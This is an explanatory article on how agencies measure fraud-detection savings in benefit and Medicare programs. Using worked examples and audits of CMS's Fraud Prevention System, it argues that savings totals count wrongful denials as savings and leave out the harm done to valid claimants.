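# Recovered dollars as a measure of fraud and error detection, and the wrongful denials it leaves out

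## How claims are flagged and what counts as savings

Governments and insurers pay claims for things such as unemployment benefit, medical bills, food assistance, tax credits and business loans. Some claims are false, and others contain mistakes by the claimant or the office that handles them, so agencies and insurers screen claims. The methods range from a clerk with a checklist to a machine-learning model that scores every bill before payment. A flag marks a claim, payment or person for checking, or marks money to be stopped or recovered. It can come from a rule, a model or a human reviewer.

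The agencies that run such systems and the companies that sell them usually describe the results in dollars. In *Code and Consequences*, the legal scholar Gilman (2026) traces much of the spending on fraud-detection software for public benefits to vendors' promises of efficiency, accuracy and cost savings. To judge those promises, readers need to know that "fraud", "error" and "savings" each have a narrower meaning in audit reports than in the press.

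### Improper payments and fraud

Most of the American definitions and national estimates come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or one of the wrong amount, whatever the cause. GAO's *Improper Payments* (April 2026) reports that federal agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programs for fiscal year 2025.

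Overpayments made up $153.1 billion of that total. Another $14.3 billion was "unknown" payments, meaning the agency lacked the documents to tell whether it had paid correctly. Underpayments, where people received less than they were due, came to $10.0 billion. The remaining $8.4 billion went to people who were entitled to it, but the payments broke a statute or regulation.

Fraud is narrower than improper payment and means obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but a payment can also be improper because a caseworker typed the wrong figure. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* explains that agency officials decide whether a payment was improper, while only a court or a similar body can decide that somebody committed fraud. GAO adds that a program's improper-payment estimate can't be used to determine the extent of fraud in it. So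 an agency that announces $50 million in improper payments has not announced $50 million in fraud, though headlines often treat the two as the same.

GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates the federal government's direct losses to fraud at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, or 3 to 7 percent of what it commits to spend. Because successful fraud is hidden, GAO combined data on fraud that courts had confirmed or investigators suspected with assumptions about fraud that nobody had detected. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible values for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the totals. Ninety percent of the results fell inside the published range. The White House budget office disagreed with the estimate, and GAO stood by it. GAO also warned against applying the percentages to any single program, so they can't be used to judge a particular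 detection system.

The estimate for unemployment insurance during the pandemic is better supported, since GAO started from a sample of actual payments. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives a likely range of $100 billion to $135 billion in fraud between April 2020 and May 2023, which is 11 to 15 percent of all the benefits that states paid. The Department of Labor thought this too high, but even half the lower figure would be $50 billion. Gilman attributes much of the theft to criminal groups that used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states. Gilman, a severe critic of fraud-detection algorithms, still concludes that governments need to fight fraud.

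### One claim, from filing to decision

Suppose a warehouse worker loses his job and files for unemployment benefits. The agency first compares his claim with other records, such as employers' wage reports and lists of people who have died. The US Treasury runs a matching service called Do Not Pay, which lets agencies look up payees before sending money.

A match of this sort shows only that two files agree or disagree. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), by GAO's chief scientist, gives an example from health insurance tax credits. GAO compared the list of recipients with death records and, in preliminary results, found over 58,000 recipients recorded as dead. In about 7,000 of these cases, the recorded death came before the person enrolled, which looks improper. The other matches leave more room for innocent explanations, such as a death partway through the year that the family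 had not yet reported, so somebody has to check the dates.

Next comes a rule or a score. In CMS's *Fraud Prevention System* (2014), the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, sorts its models into four types and illustrates them with a credit card:

- A rule fires when the card pays for a television in Florida although its holder lives in California and has bought no flight.
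- An anomaly model picks out a card that buys more televisions in one day than 99 percent of cardholders do.
- A predictive model looks for the pattern of purchases that earlier fraud cases followed.
- A network model notices that the delivery address or phone number has a link to earlier bad charges.

None of these proves that anyone did wrong. A cardholder who drove to Florida also trips the rule, and a hotel owner refitting the rooms looks like an anomaly. The warehouse worker might trip a simple rule because his last paycheck arrived late, so his employer's records show wages in a week for which he claimed benefits.

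What happens to a flagged claim depends on whether a person reviews it. Thomas recommends a "human in the loop", meaning that the software advises and a person makes the final decision. Some agencies have skipped that step. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and Gilman reports that no human took part in the accusations. Software can also work in the claimant's favor. The Small Business Administration, which oversaw pandemic loans to businesses, used a machine-learning tool to clear batches of loans that an earlier automated screen had flagged but that looked low-risk.

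The last step is acting on the flag, and the options go beyond paying or refusing the claim. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), by the inspector general of the US health department, lists what can follow a flag on a doctor or a medical supplier. Software may deny the claim outright or hold it until a reviewer has read it. The agency may put payments into escrow, then deduct any debt and pay out the rest when it lifts the hold. If it has already paid, it sends a demand letter. It may also refer the case to law enforcement or withdraw the right to bill Medicare. An agency may likewise pay a benefit claimant, hold or refuse the claim, terminate the benefit or send a debt notice.

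If a reviewer notices the late paycheck, the warehouse worker gets his money weeks after he needed it. If nobody does, he is wrongfully denied. A wrongful denial is a refusal, termination or debt imposed on someone who was entitled to the money or service.

Claims can be flagged with very simple methods. After a GAO recommendation, the Small Business Administration screened its early pandemic loans with fixed rules and no AI, and Thomas credits that screen with identifying $4.7 billion in loans to ineligible borrowers or for unauthorized uses. Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than division, claiming welfare debts from people by spreading their yearly income evenly over fortnights. Whether a claim is flagged by division or by a neural network, the flag can be right or wrong, and an evaluator has to count the same things.

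### Four outcomes and two error rates

Every claim that passes through such a system is improper and flagged, improper and missed, valid and flagged, or valid and paid. A flag on a valid claim is a false positive. Thomas notes that false positives can delay or deny payments to rightful recipients, and that if there are too many wrong results, staff may spend more time finding the software's mistakes than the software saves.

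Take an invented agency with 10,000 claims, of which 500 are improper. Its system catches 400 of those and also flags 475 valid claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Valid | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of all valid claims that get flagged. In the "valid" row, that is 475 out of 9,500, or 5 percent. The wrong-flag share is the share of all flags that are false positives. In the "flagged" column, that is 475 out of 875, or 54 percent. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the system leaves 95 percent of honest claimants alone, even though most of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

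The gap between the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong widens as improper claims become rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were improper, and the system still caught 80 percent of them and flagged 5 percent of valid ones, it would flag 80 improper claims and 495 valid ones. The false positive rate would still be 5 percent, but 86 percent of the flags would be wrong.

A real agency at first knows only how many claims it flagged and how many it let through. To fill in the rest of this table, someone has to determine whether the flagged claims were valid, and do the same for a sample of the others.

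### What agencies mean by savings

If reviewers decide the warehouse worker was overpaid by $10,000 over a year, the whole $10,000 counts as identified savings, which is the full value of payments flagged as improper. Agencies seldom get everything back, so auditors reduce the sum to what they expect the agency to recover or avoid paying. If they expect a quarter, based on experience, the adjusted savings are $2,500. Over the next two years he repays $1,000, which counts as recovered dollars, the money actually paid back after a flag. If the agency had stopped the claim before the first payment, it would have reported the $10,000 as averted spending. HHS OIG makes the same distinction, counting a payment as "avoided" if the money was never paid out and as "recovered" if it was.

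These figures can differ greatly. GAO found that states identified about $55.8 billion in unemployment overpayments between March 2020 and March 2023 and recovered about $6.8 billion, roughly 12 percent. States classed only $5.3 billion of the overpayments as fraudulent and recovered $1.2 billion of that. The $5.3 billion is about a twentieth of the estimated fraud loss over almost the same period, which was at least $100 billion. Medicare's Fraud Prevention System has a similar gap. HHS OIG put adjusted savings from overpayment demands and law enforcement referrals at about 10 percent of identified savings.

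Averted spending can be hard to measure. An agency that refuses a single bill knows the amount billed, but an agency that bars a doctor from billing has to guess what that doctor would have charged in the following months, because those bills are never submitted. CMS concedes that such future costs are difficult to estimate with certainty.

Headline totals often combine these different kinds of savings. Axios' *HHS watchdog finds more than $16B in health savings* (2025) reported that the health department's inspector general had identified $16.6 billion in "real and potential savings" over six months. Investigations accounted for $3.5 billion due back to the government, and audits for another $451 million that it would recoup. More than $12 billion depended on the department adopting recommended policy changes. The largest example in the story was the $7.7 billion Medicare could have saved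 by paying lower rates for certain beds in small rural hospitals, a price cut that could be identified without flagging any claims.

Agencies and vendors cite totals like these as evidence that a flagging system works, but the totals may not show that if nobody has counted the valid claims the system denied or delayed.

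## Theory: how wrongful denials enter a savings total

A wrongful denial usually raises a savings total, because the agency keeps the money whether or not the claimant was entitled to it. A short formula gives the size of the increase.

Suppose every claim is worth the same sum, v. A system stops TP improper claims (the letters stand for "true positives") and FP valid ones. Each improper claim it stops saves v. Each valid claim it stops also leaves v in the agency's account, at least at first. Some of the wrongly denied people then appeal. Let a be the share who appeal, and o the share of those appeals that succeed. The agency ends up paying a × o of the valid claims it stopped and keeps the money for the rest, so:

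Reported savings = v × [TP + FP × (1 − a × o)]

If one in ten wrongly denied people appeals and four in five of those appeals succeed, a × o, the share of wrongful denials overturned, is 8 percent. A wrongful denial then adds, on average, 92 percent as much to the total as a correct one. Wrongful denials add nothing only if everyone wrongly denied appeals and wins.

The formula favors the agency by assuming that someone subtracts the claims paid after an appeal. A total of identified savings would still include them, because it counts every flagged payment in full. Even with the subtraction, a successful appeal only brings that claim's entry back to zero, so the total is the same whether someone received their rent money on the first day or after five months.

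### Two systems compared

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims of $1,000 each, of which 500 are improper. System A flags 600 claims and System B flags 2,000. The agency denies every flagged claim. As above, 10 percent of wrongly denied people appeal, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims stopped | 400 | 450 |
| Improper claims missed | 100 | 50 |
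| Valid claims denied | 200 | 1,550 |
| False positive rate (valid claims denied, out of 9,500) | 2.1% | 16.3% |
| Wrong-flag share (valid claims, out of all flags) | 33.3% | 77.5% |
| Value of improper claims stopped | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Reported savings | $584,000 | $1,876,000 |

B's reported savings are more than three times A's, but B stops only 50 more improper claims and denies 1,350 more valid ones. Of the $1,292,000 difference, $50,000 comes from improper claims and $1,242,000 is money owed to people who never received it.

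If the agency denied 2,000 claims at random, it would stop about 100 improper claims and 1,900 valid ones, and it would report savings of $1,848,000, only $28,000 less than B. If it denied all 10,000 claims, it would report $9.24 million. The total mostly measures how many claims the agency denied.

On average, each extra flag adds at least $920 to the savings total, whatever kind of claim is flagged. A manager whose bonus depends on the total therefore has a reason to keep lowering the threshold for flagging claims, and cannot tell from the total when to stop.

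### When the total misleads most

The total is a worse guide when improper claims are rare. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 claims are improper, and B still catches 90 percent of improper claims and flags 16.3 percent of valid ones. It now stops 90 improper claims and about 1,615 valid ones. The value of the improper claims it stops falls by 80 percent, to $90,000, but reported savings fall by only 16 percent, to about $1.58 million. Less than 6 percent of those savings come from improper claims.

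The 5 percent in the main example is close to official estimates for the large U.S. health programs. Fierce Healthcare reported an improper payment rate of 6.55 percent for traditional Medicare in fiscal year 2025, and TechTarget's *Medicaid improper payments increase, reaching $37.39B* gave 6.12 percent for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Both rates are shares of dollars, not claims. They also include more than fraud, so a system that looks only for fraud is looking for something rarer.

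The savings total also depends on who has to prove what. Imagine two offices that use System B. In the first, a caseworker has to find evidence of an error before refusing a flagged claim, and suppose this clears nine in ten of the valid ones. That leaves 155 wrongful denials, and the office reports about $593,000. The second office sends every flagged person a letter demanding proof of entitlement and refuses anyone who doesn't supply it. If nobody manages to, it reports the full $1,876,000. Both offices stop the same 450 improper claims, but the second reports about $1.28 million more because of its rule about proof.

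Putting the burden of proof on claimants also makes appeal results less reliable. A person who was entitled to the money but can't find a payslip from three years ago will lose, and the agency will record the denial as upheld. A low overturn rate may mean that the flags were accurate, or that people had lost their paperwork.

Difficult appeals also raise the total, so an agency could report more savings by making its appeal form longer. If nobody appealed, B would report $2 million. If half the wrongly denied people appealed and four in five of those appeals succeeded, it would report $1.38 million. If they all appealed with the same success rate, B would still report $760,000, compared with A's $440,000.

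The low appeal rate in the example is realistic. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, covers the private plans that offer Medicare benefits. It examines prior authorization, the rule that an insurer must approve some treatments in advance. The insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed ones. The insurers therefore reversed about 9 percent of all denials, close to the 8 percent in the example.

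These rates cover all denials, but a and o refer only to wrongful ones. KFF notes that some of the reversed denials may have started with a missing document, and people who appeal may have better cases than people who don't. So the KFF figures don't give exact values for a and o. Appeal rates in the data range from 1.6 percent of denials at one insurer to 19.9 percent at another. With o held at 80 percent, System B would report $1.98 million at the lower rate and $1.75 million at the higher one.

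### Selective labels

Wrongful denials are hard for an agency to find in its own records, because the records hold outcomes only for some claims, and the agency's earlier decisions determined which ones.

In machine learning, a label is the recorded right answer for a case, here "improper" or "valid". *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and three colleagues, named the problem. In its main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can directly check an algorithm that would have released someone the judge jailed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to "verification bias" in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is when doctors give the definitive examination only to selected patients.

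Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction. It starts with the most lenient judge, who released the most people and so has the most known outcomes. The algorithm then selects more people to jail from that released group, riskiest first, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. A researcher can then compare how often people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to appear. This requires no guesses about defendants whom nobody released, but cases must reach the judges more or less at random.

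In bail and lending, outcomes are missing for the people who were refused. When an insurer investigates suspicious claims, they are missing for the claims it paid without investigating. A benefits agency that denies claims on a flag alone lacks outcomes for both the claims it denies and the claims it pays, and it may record wrong outcomes for the denied ones. If it treats an uncontested denial as a confirmed improper payment, it will count 1,876 of System B's 2,000 flags (94 percent) as correct, when only 22.5 percent were. A model trained on those records would learn to flag more claims like the 1,426 valid ones that the agency never paid.

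Recent work on fraud models deals well with missed fraud. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a case without a fraud finding as unlabeled rather than valid, because it may not have been audited or the audit may have missed the fraud. The method assumes that confirmed frauds are correctly labeled, which is reasonable when an investigator has established the facts but not when a denial went uncontested.

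Official blacklists are a doubtful substitute. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) compared its rankings of health care providers with lists of providers that officials had acted against. Of 83 revocations, 27 were for failing standards or enrollment rules, and only two were for billing abuse or false information. The paper warns that a provider's presence on or absence from a list does not establish whether it committed fraud.

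The problem gets worse when an agency keeps retraining its model on the cases the model chose. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, and both had a weight of 1 in the simulated probability of fraud. The insurer investigated 1,000 claims in each of 50 runs.

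The insurer kept picking the claim that scored 1 on both characteristics. The probability of fraud for that claim depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit the results as well as 1 and 1. The estimates settled on wrong values, and more investigations of the same kind couldn't correct them. Revelas and colleagues then let the insurer choose at random, giving likelier frauds a better chance of selection, and it learned the true weights. These claims were simulated, and the researchers note that a test on real ones would need a set that an insurer had picked at random and fully investigated, which insurers tend not to have.

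*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds the same problem in models whose use changes the data they later learn from, such as those used in lending. If a lender retrains only on applicants it accepted, its model can end up arbitrarily far from the one it would reach with everyone's outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argued in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the usual statistical corrections do not reliably help. These corrections give extra weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in the data, but if reviewers always skip a certain kind of claim, there are no examples of it to weight.

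### Testing a fraud model when outcomes are missing

Some comparisons are still possible using a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* through an example about small loans. When a loan officer approves someone who defaults, the lender sees the loss. When the officer refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears the loss and no record of the mistake exists.

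Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to officers who have an AI adviser and officers who don't. The two groups of applicants will contain about the same number of people who would default. The lender can count the defaulters each group of officers approved, and the rest must be among the applicants they refused. The lender doesn't know the total number of would-be defaulters in either group, but because the totals are about the same, they cancel out when the lender subtracts one group's results from the other's. The lender can then work out which officers wrongly refused more people, and by how many.

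The same subtraction would work for Systems A and B if an agency split its claims between them at random and properly investigated every flag. The system that caught more improper claims would have missed correspondingly fewer.

An AI system that has never made live decisions is harder to judge. The AI would have approved some applicants whom the officers refused, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The lender can only get a range, from the case where all of them default to the case where all of them repay. The more often the AI would approve people the officers refused, the wider the range.

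Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies systems that block transactions automatically. Deng defines the blocking error as the share of blocked transactions that were legitimate, which is the same as the wrong-flag share, and proves that past records alone can't establish its current value. The transactions blocked today, whose true status nobody has yet learned, could all be fraudulent or all be legitimate, and the records up to today would be identical in either case.

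Deng proposes sending a random sample of transactions to human auditors, including ones the system would otherwise have handled alone, and setting a limit in advance on how fast the error rate might be changing. The system may act by itself only where the audits support it. Deng tested this with simulated audits on three financial datasets. Assuming no change over time, the system could decide between 67 and 84 percent of cases by itself, while people still had to review between 24 and 46 percent of all cases, audits included. Auditing too few cases delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while auditing too many used up the staff time that automation was supposed to free.

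### The case for counting dollars

The dollar total has the advantage of reflecting the size of each loss. A count of errors treats a $40 slip and a $400,000 fake invoice as equal, and a target for errors found would give staff a reason to chase the slips. The dollar total is also cheap to compile, since payments and repayments are already in the accounts, and an auditor can trace a recovered dollar to a deposit. Finding out how many denials were wrong means paying staff to reopen files and contact people.

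Dollar savings can also be compared with what a control costs to run. Thomas reports a Treasury estimate that its Do Not Pay service produced net benefits of $109 million in its first year of access to the full federal death records, and adds that preventing bad payments generally costs less than recovering them. Recovered dollars can understate what a control achieves, because some people stop submitting bad claims once they expect their claims to be checked. Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023) found that a Medicare audit program saved $24 to $29 for each dollar spent on it, mostly by deterring later care rather than reclaiming past payments.

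The best evidence that pursuing dollars can be compatible with accuracy comes from tax audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to simulate different ways of picking 600 returns a year to audit. They used audits from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and carried out almost line by line, so they in effect knew the right answer for every return in the data.

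Auditing the returns with the largest predicted underpayment brought in $43.6 million over the period, compared with $12.7 million for auditing returns at random. It also subjected fewer honest taxpayers to audits, since 36.5 percent of its audits found less than $200 owed, compared with 53.1 percent of the random ones. When an examiner has checked every return, every dollar in the total was owed, so a higher total means better targeting.

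The same simulation shows why an agency still needs some random checks. The dollar-seeking method's estimate of average underpayment across all taxpayers was off by 16.4 percent. Henderson and colleagues designed an alternative that favors risky returns but gives the others a known chance of selection, so that a statistician can correct for the uneven odds. It collected $41.5 million, and its estimate was off by 0.4 percent on average, although individual runs varied a lot.

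Benefit agencies can use the dollar total as a measure of quality under similar conditions, if someone independent verifies each flag before its dollars count. This removes the valid claims from the formula and leaves v × TP. A would then report $400,000 and B $450,000. B's extra 1,400 flags produce only $50,000, which the inflated totals hid, so B is worth its extra work only if a check costs less than about $36.

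The reviewer must be willing to disagree with the system. Ugale (*Bias in the Loop*, 2026) warns that reviewers of flagged cases tend to rely too much on the AI's risk score and on fraud patterns they already know. A reviewer who just confirms high scores would again count denied valid claims as savings.

The agency also has to pay valid claims on time. B could verify every flag correctly and report an accurate $450,000, yet hold 1,550 valid claims for months while checking them. The total would be the same however long those people waited.

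SNAP, the federal food assistance program, comes fairly close to measuring verified dollars. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw a random sample of households each month, reopen their files, interview them again and work out the correct benefit. The error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so a state can't improve it by paying eligible families too little. The records also provide labels for a model that don't depend on earlier flags. Chohlas-Wood used them to simulate checks before the state pays, and estimated that risk scores alone would cost about seven times as much as risk scores combined with AI flags that point reviewers to a specific discrepancy. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of the AI's flags are correct, which nobody has yet shown in practice.

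Auditors measure a state's payment error rate using a sample of households that receive benefits. A family that the state wrongly turned away isn't in the sample, so the state could refuse a thousand eligible families without raising its rate.

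## Audits of reported savings: Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

In the Small Business Jobs Act of 2010, Congress ordered the US health department to screen Medicare claims with predictive models before paying them, and gave it $100 million for the work. Congress also required the department's inspector general to certify the savings in each of the first three years. CMS started the Fraud Prevention System on June 30, 2011.

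Under the Act, if the inspector general certified that the savings were nil or only nominal, the health secretary could halt the system's expansion for up to a year. Congress also wanted each annual report to review whether the technology had affected patients' access to care or the quality of that care, and how it had affected providers (the doctors, clinics, home health agencies and suppliers who bill Medicare). The clause on halting the expansion doesn't mention either review.

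The system mostly flags providers rather than single bills. It runs every claim through its models, gathers the alerts about each provider and ranks providers by risk. Private contractors then investigate the highest-ranked providers by visiting offices, interviewing patients and reading medical records. According to CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Second Implementation Year* (2014), contractors took up 817 of the system's leads that year. CMS acted against 938 providers, more than the number of leads, partly because one lead could expose a whole network.

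### The first year

In *Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012), CMS put the system's savings at $115.4 million and its costs at $34.7 million, a return of $3.30 for each dollar spent. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not confirm those figures. More than half of the reported savings, $68.2 million, was the value of cases that contractors had referred to law enforcement. CMS had assumed, without supporting data, that the government would recover all of it.

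Another $13.9 million in reported savings came from revoking providers' right to bill Medicare. CMS counted a year's worth of each provider's past billing as saved, which assumes that none of it was legitimate. HHS OIG checked one revoked provider and found that some of its patients went on to receive the same type of service elsewhere, so CMS had probably counted money that Medicare went on spending. The auditors similarly doubted the $11.1 million that CMS credited to an automatic rule, because CMS assumed that every claim the rule denied was improper.

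In its first audit, HHS OIG discussed valid claims only because they reduce the savings. It told CMS to account for legitimate services and for denied claims that Medicare later pays. All five of its recommendations were about measuring savings and costs.

### How the adjustment works

For the second year, CMS and HHS OIG developed adjustment factors to turn identified savings into adjusted savings. Contractors attribute an action to the system if one of its leads started the investigation or contributed to one already open. CMS then multiplies the money involved by a percentage that depends on the type of action.

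About 11.8 percent of cases referred to law enforcement had ended in a guilty verdict or plea, and courts had ordered defendants in those cases to pay 49.7 percent of the estimated value. CMS multiplied the two rates to get a factor of 5.9 percent, so a $1 million referral counts as $59,000. For overpayment demands, CMS used each contractor's past collection rate, which ranged from 9 to 40 percent.

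To value denied bills, CMS estimated what Medicare would have paid, which for some types of service is as little as 37 percent of the billed amount. It then counted 93.3 percent of that estimate to allow for denials overturned on appeal. CMS had no appeal records for the system's own denials, so it used the rate from a random sample of Medicare claims. It considered this cautious because denials of suspicious claims should be upheld on appeal more often than denials of claims picked at random.

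The appeals factor corresponds to the term 1 − a × o in the formula above, with a × o equal to 6.7 percent, so denials of valid claims still count as savings if nobody appealed them.

The factor for revoked providers comes closer to testing whether the claims were valid. CMS measured what Medicare later spent on similar services elsewhere for these providers' patients, treated that spending as a sign of legitimate care, and subtracted it from the savings. This left 24 percent of the original figure for home health agencies and 52 percent for doctors and others who bill Medicare's outpatient program. By CMS's own method, about three quarters of what revoked home health agencies had billed was legitimate.

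CMS thinks this overstates the legitimate share, since some fraudsters bill for visits that never took place. But the method can also overstate savings, because if a patient needed a home nurse and couldn't find another agency, the money Medicare didn't spend on that care counts as a saving.

### What the auditors certified

HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* certified both savings totals for the second year. The third-year audit also certified both, and the difference between them was again large.

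| Period | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Cost | Return CMS announced | Return HHS OIG certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2012 | $115.4m | none | $34.7m | 3.3 to 1 | none |
| Oct. 2012 to Sept. 2013 | $210.7m | $54.2m | $40.5m | 5 to 1 | $1.34 per dollar |
| 2014 | $454.0m | $133.2m | $46.9m | 10 to 1 | $2.84 per dollar |

Contractors had reported even more for 2014, $586 million. HHS OIG reviewed case files and removed actions to which the system had contributed nothing. In one case, a contractor had opened an investigation based on its own data analysis, and the action was already under way when an analyst noticed that the system had also produced a lead on that provider. The contractor reported the $981,000 from that action as the system's savings.

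The auditors' own test was generous in another way. In a different investigation, the system added two providers to a list from other sources. The auditors credited the system with all of the resulting $16 million because nobody could separate out its share.

The adjustment factors removed far more money than the attribution check:

| Type of action in 2014 | Identified savings | Share kept | Adjusted savings |
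|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | $142.3m | 6% | $8.4m |
| Revoked billing rights | $135.6m | 55% | $75.2m |
| Overpayment demands | $134.8m | 15% | $20.8m |
| Claims held for review, then denied | $24.0m | 59% | $14.2m |
| Payment suspensions | $9.8m | 96% | $9.5m |
| Claims rejected automatically by the system | $6.0m | 67% | $4.0m |
| Other automatic denials | $1.5m | 78% | $1.1m |
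| Total | $454.0m | 29% | $133.2m |

More than half of the adjusted savings come from revocations, for which CMS has to estimate the cost of bills that providers would have submitted. Without revocations, the adjusted savings would be $58 million and the return about $1.24 per dollar spent.

### The dispute over which figure to use

A month after the third-year audit came out in June 2015, CMS (2015) announced a 10 to 1 return, which is roughly the identified savings divided by the cost. CMS's acting head, Andy Slavitt, said that "very few investments" do so well for taxpayers.

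CMS had a serious argument for using identified savings. Money is hardest to recover from the worst offenders, who may run a false storefront with no patients and move the proceeds abroad. It is easier to recover from an established clinic that inflates some of its bills, because Medicare can deduct the debt from later payments. Judging contractors by what they collect would give them a reason to pursue clinics and ignore the storefronts. CMS also pointed to providers who behave better because they know they are being watched, an effect that neither total includes. It told HHS OIG that it would continue to rely mainly on identified savings when deciding whether to expand the system.

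HHS OIG replied that identified savings do not show the true return, since Medicare recovers or avoids only part of them, and that the decision should be based on adjusted savings. OIG was right about the return, because money that Medicare never gets back is not a return. CMS was also right that a collection target would distort its contractors' work.

But CMS preferred to measure how much potential fraud the system uncovers. For that, it would need to know how much of the potential fraud was real, which a better estimate of collections doesn't show.

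HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017) found that CMS, which had 89 models by the end of 2015, could not trace savings to individual models. CMS also evaluated the models on identified savings, without considering how much money it expected to prevent or recover. A model that produced large, uncollectable demands could therefore rate among the best.

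Adjusted savings from overpayment demands and law enforcement referrals were only about 10 percent of identified savings. A later HHS OIG report, *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes*, attributed this to slow referrals from investigators to the companies that collect the debts, the difficulty of collecting from the providers involved, and the lack of a standard way to value a law enforcement case.

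A collection rate can be low because fraudsters disappear or because honest clinics get mistaken demands withdrawn, and an auditor can't tell which from the rate alone.

### What the audits leave out

HHS OIG tested whether the Fraud Prevention System had contributed to each action it examined, whether the adjustment factors were reasonable and whether the costs were correct. The auditors read contractors' notes and interviewed investigators. The steps they list do not include rechecking whether the flagged claims were valid, so their certification can't be used to determine what share of the flags were wrong.

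Contractors mark a lead "Not Suspect" if they close it without investigating, which could help show how many leads were mistaken. In 2012, CMS said it would track the number of leads that ended without any action against the provider. The table of leads in its second-year report divides all 817 between new and existing investigations and has no row for leads that came to nothing. Even a full count of those leads would be a rough measure of mistaken ones, since contractors may drop a lead for lack of time.

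Dollar figures can leave out how long payment suspensions keep a provider's money in escrow. A suspension over a credible allegation of fraud can last 18 months, or longer if officials show good cause. One based on evidence of overpayment lasts 180 days at first, and officials can extend it 180 days at a time.

CMS counts 96.3 percent of the escrowed money from suspended payments as saved because, in earlier cases, that was the share Medicare kept to cover overpayments and other federal debts. The percentage is a share of dollars, not of providers, so it doesn't show that suspension is the most accurate action, although it gives that impression.

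Suppose Medicare suspends payments to ten providers. One is a fraudulent company with $9.63 million in escrow, and the other nine are honest practices with about $41,000 each. Medicare keeps the $9.63 million and releases the rest. The factor is 96.3 percent, although nine of the ten suspensions were mistakes. CMS takes the released money out of the savings but subtracts nothing for a practice that borrowed to pay its nurses or closed before the money arrived.

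CMS has not shown that its suspensions look like this. An auditor could find out by counting the providers whose money Medicare released and measuring how long they waited. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) reports 90 suspended providers for fiscal year 2016, few enough to check them all.

CMS addressed the reviews of patients and providers that the Act required, but did not measure harm from the system. Its first two annual reports each have a section on the system's impact on both groups. The parts on patients describe harm from fraud, such as a dermatologist cutting off harmless growths to bill for surgery. The parts on providers rely on the system's design. Because it works within the 14 to 30 days that Medicare has to pay a claim, CMS concluded that it prevents payment delays for legitimate practitioners. That may be true of ordinary screening,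 but it doesn't apply to a practice whose payments CMS has suspended.

In 2012, CMS also told HHS OIG that it had introduced the system without adversely affecting providers, suppliers or patients, but offered no supporting data. The Act asked HHS OIG to recommend any changes that would reduce harm. For the first year, HHS OIG noted that CMS hadn't said whether its planned changes were meant to increase savings or limit harm. For the third year, HHS OIG reviewed CMS's plans but reported no measurement of harm, and its only recommendation was about attributing savings more accurately.

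A small pilot in the second year shows that some flagged providers were not fraudsters. A Medicare contractor contacted eight providers whom the models had flagged for improper billing but who were not under investigation. Four changed their billing within a month, saying that they had made mistakes or misread the policy. For providers who changed after the first call, the cost was under $350 each, far less than that of a medical record review.

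CMS expected Medicare to save more than $135,200 that year on one of the four, a chiropractor. The contractor achieved this with a letter and a phone call about billing policy, without first reviewing records. The chiropractor may well have been overbilling, but a nervous practitioner who stopped charging for valid treatment would have produced the same kind of saving.

### Later claims

After the third year, HHS OIG no longer had to certify the savings. For 2015, CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* reported $654.8 million in identified savings against $57.1 million in costs, or 11.5 to 1, and gave no adjusted figure. Overpayment demands had nearly tripled to $376.4 million. If the average adjustment factors from 2014 still held, the adjusted savings would be about $195 million, or roughly 3.4 to 1. HHS OIG objected that identified savings alone did not fully show the system's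 value.

The US Treasury's estimate of the net benefit of Do Not Pay has a similar gap, since it doesn't show how many living people lost a payment because a record wrongly listed them as dead.

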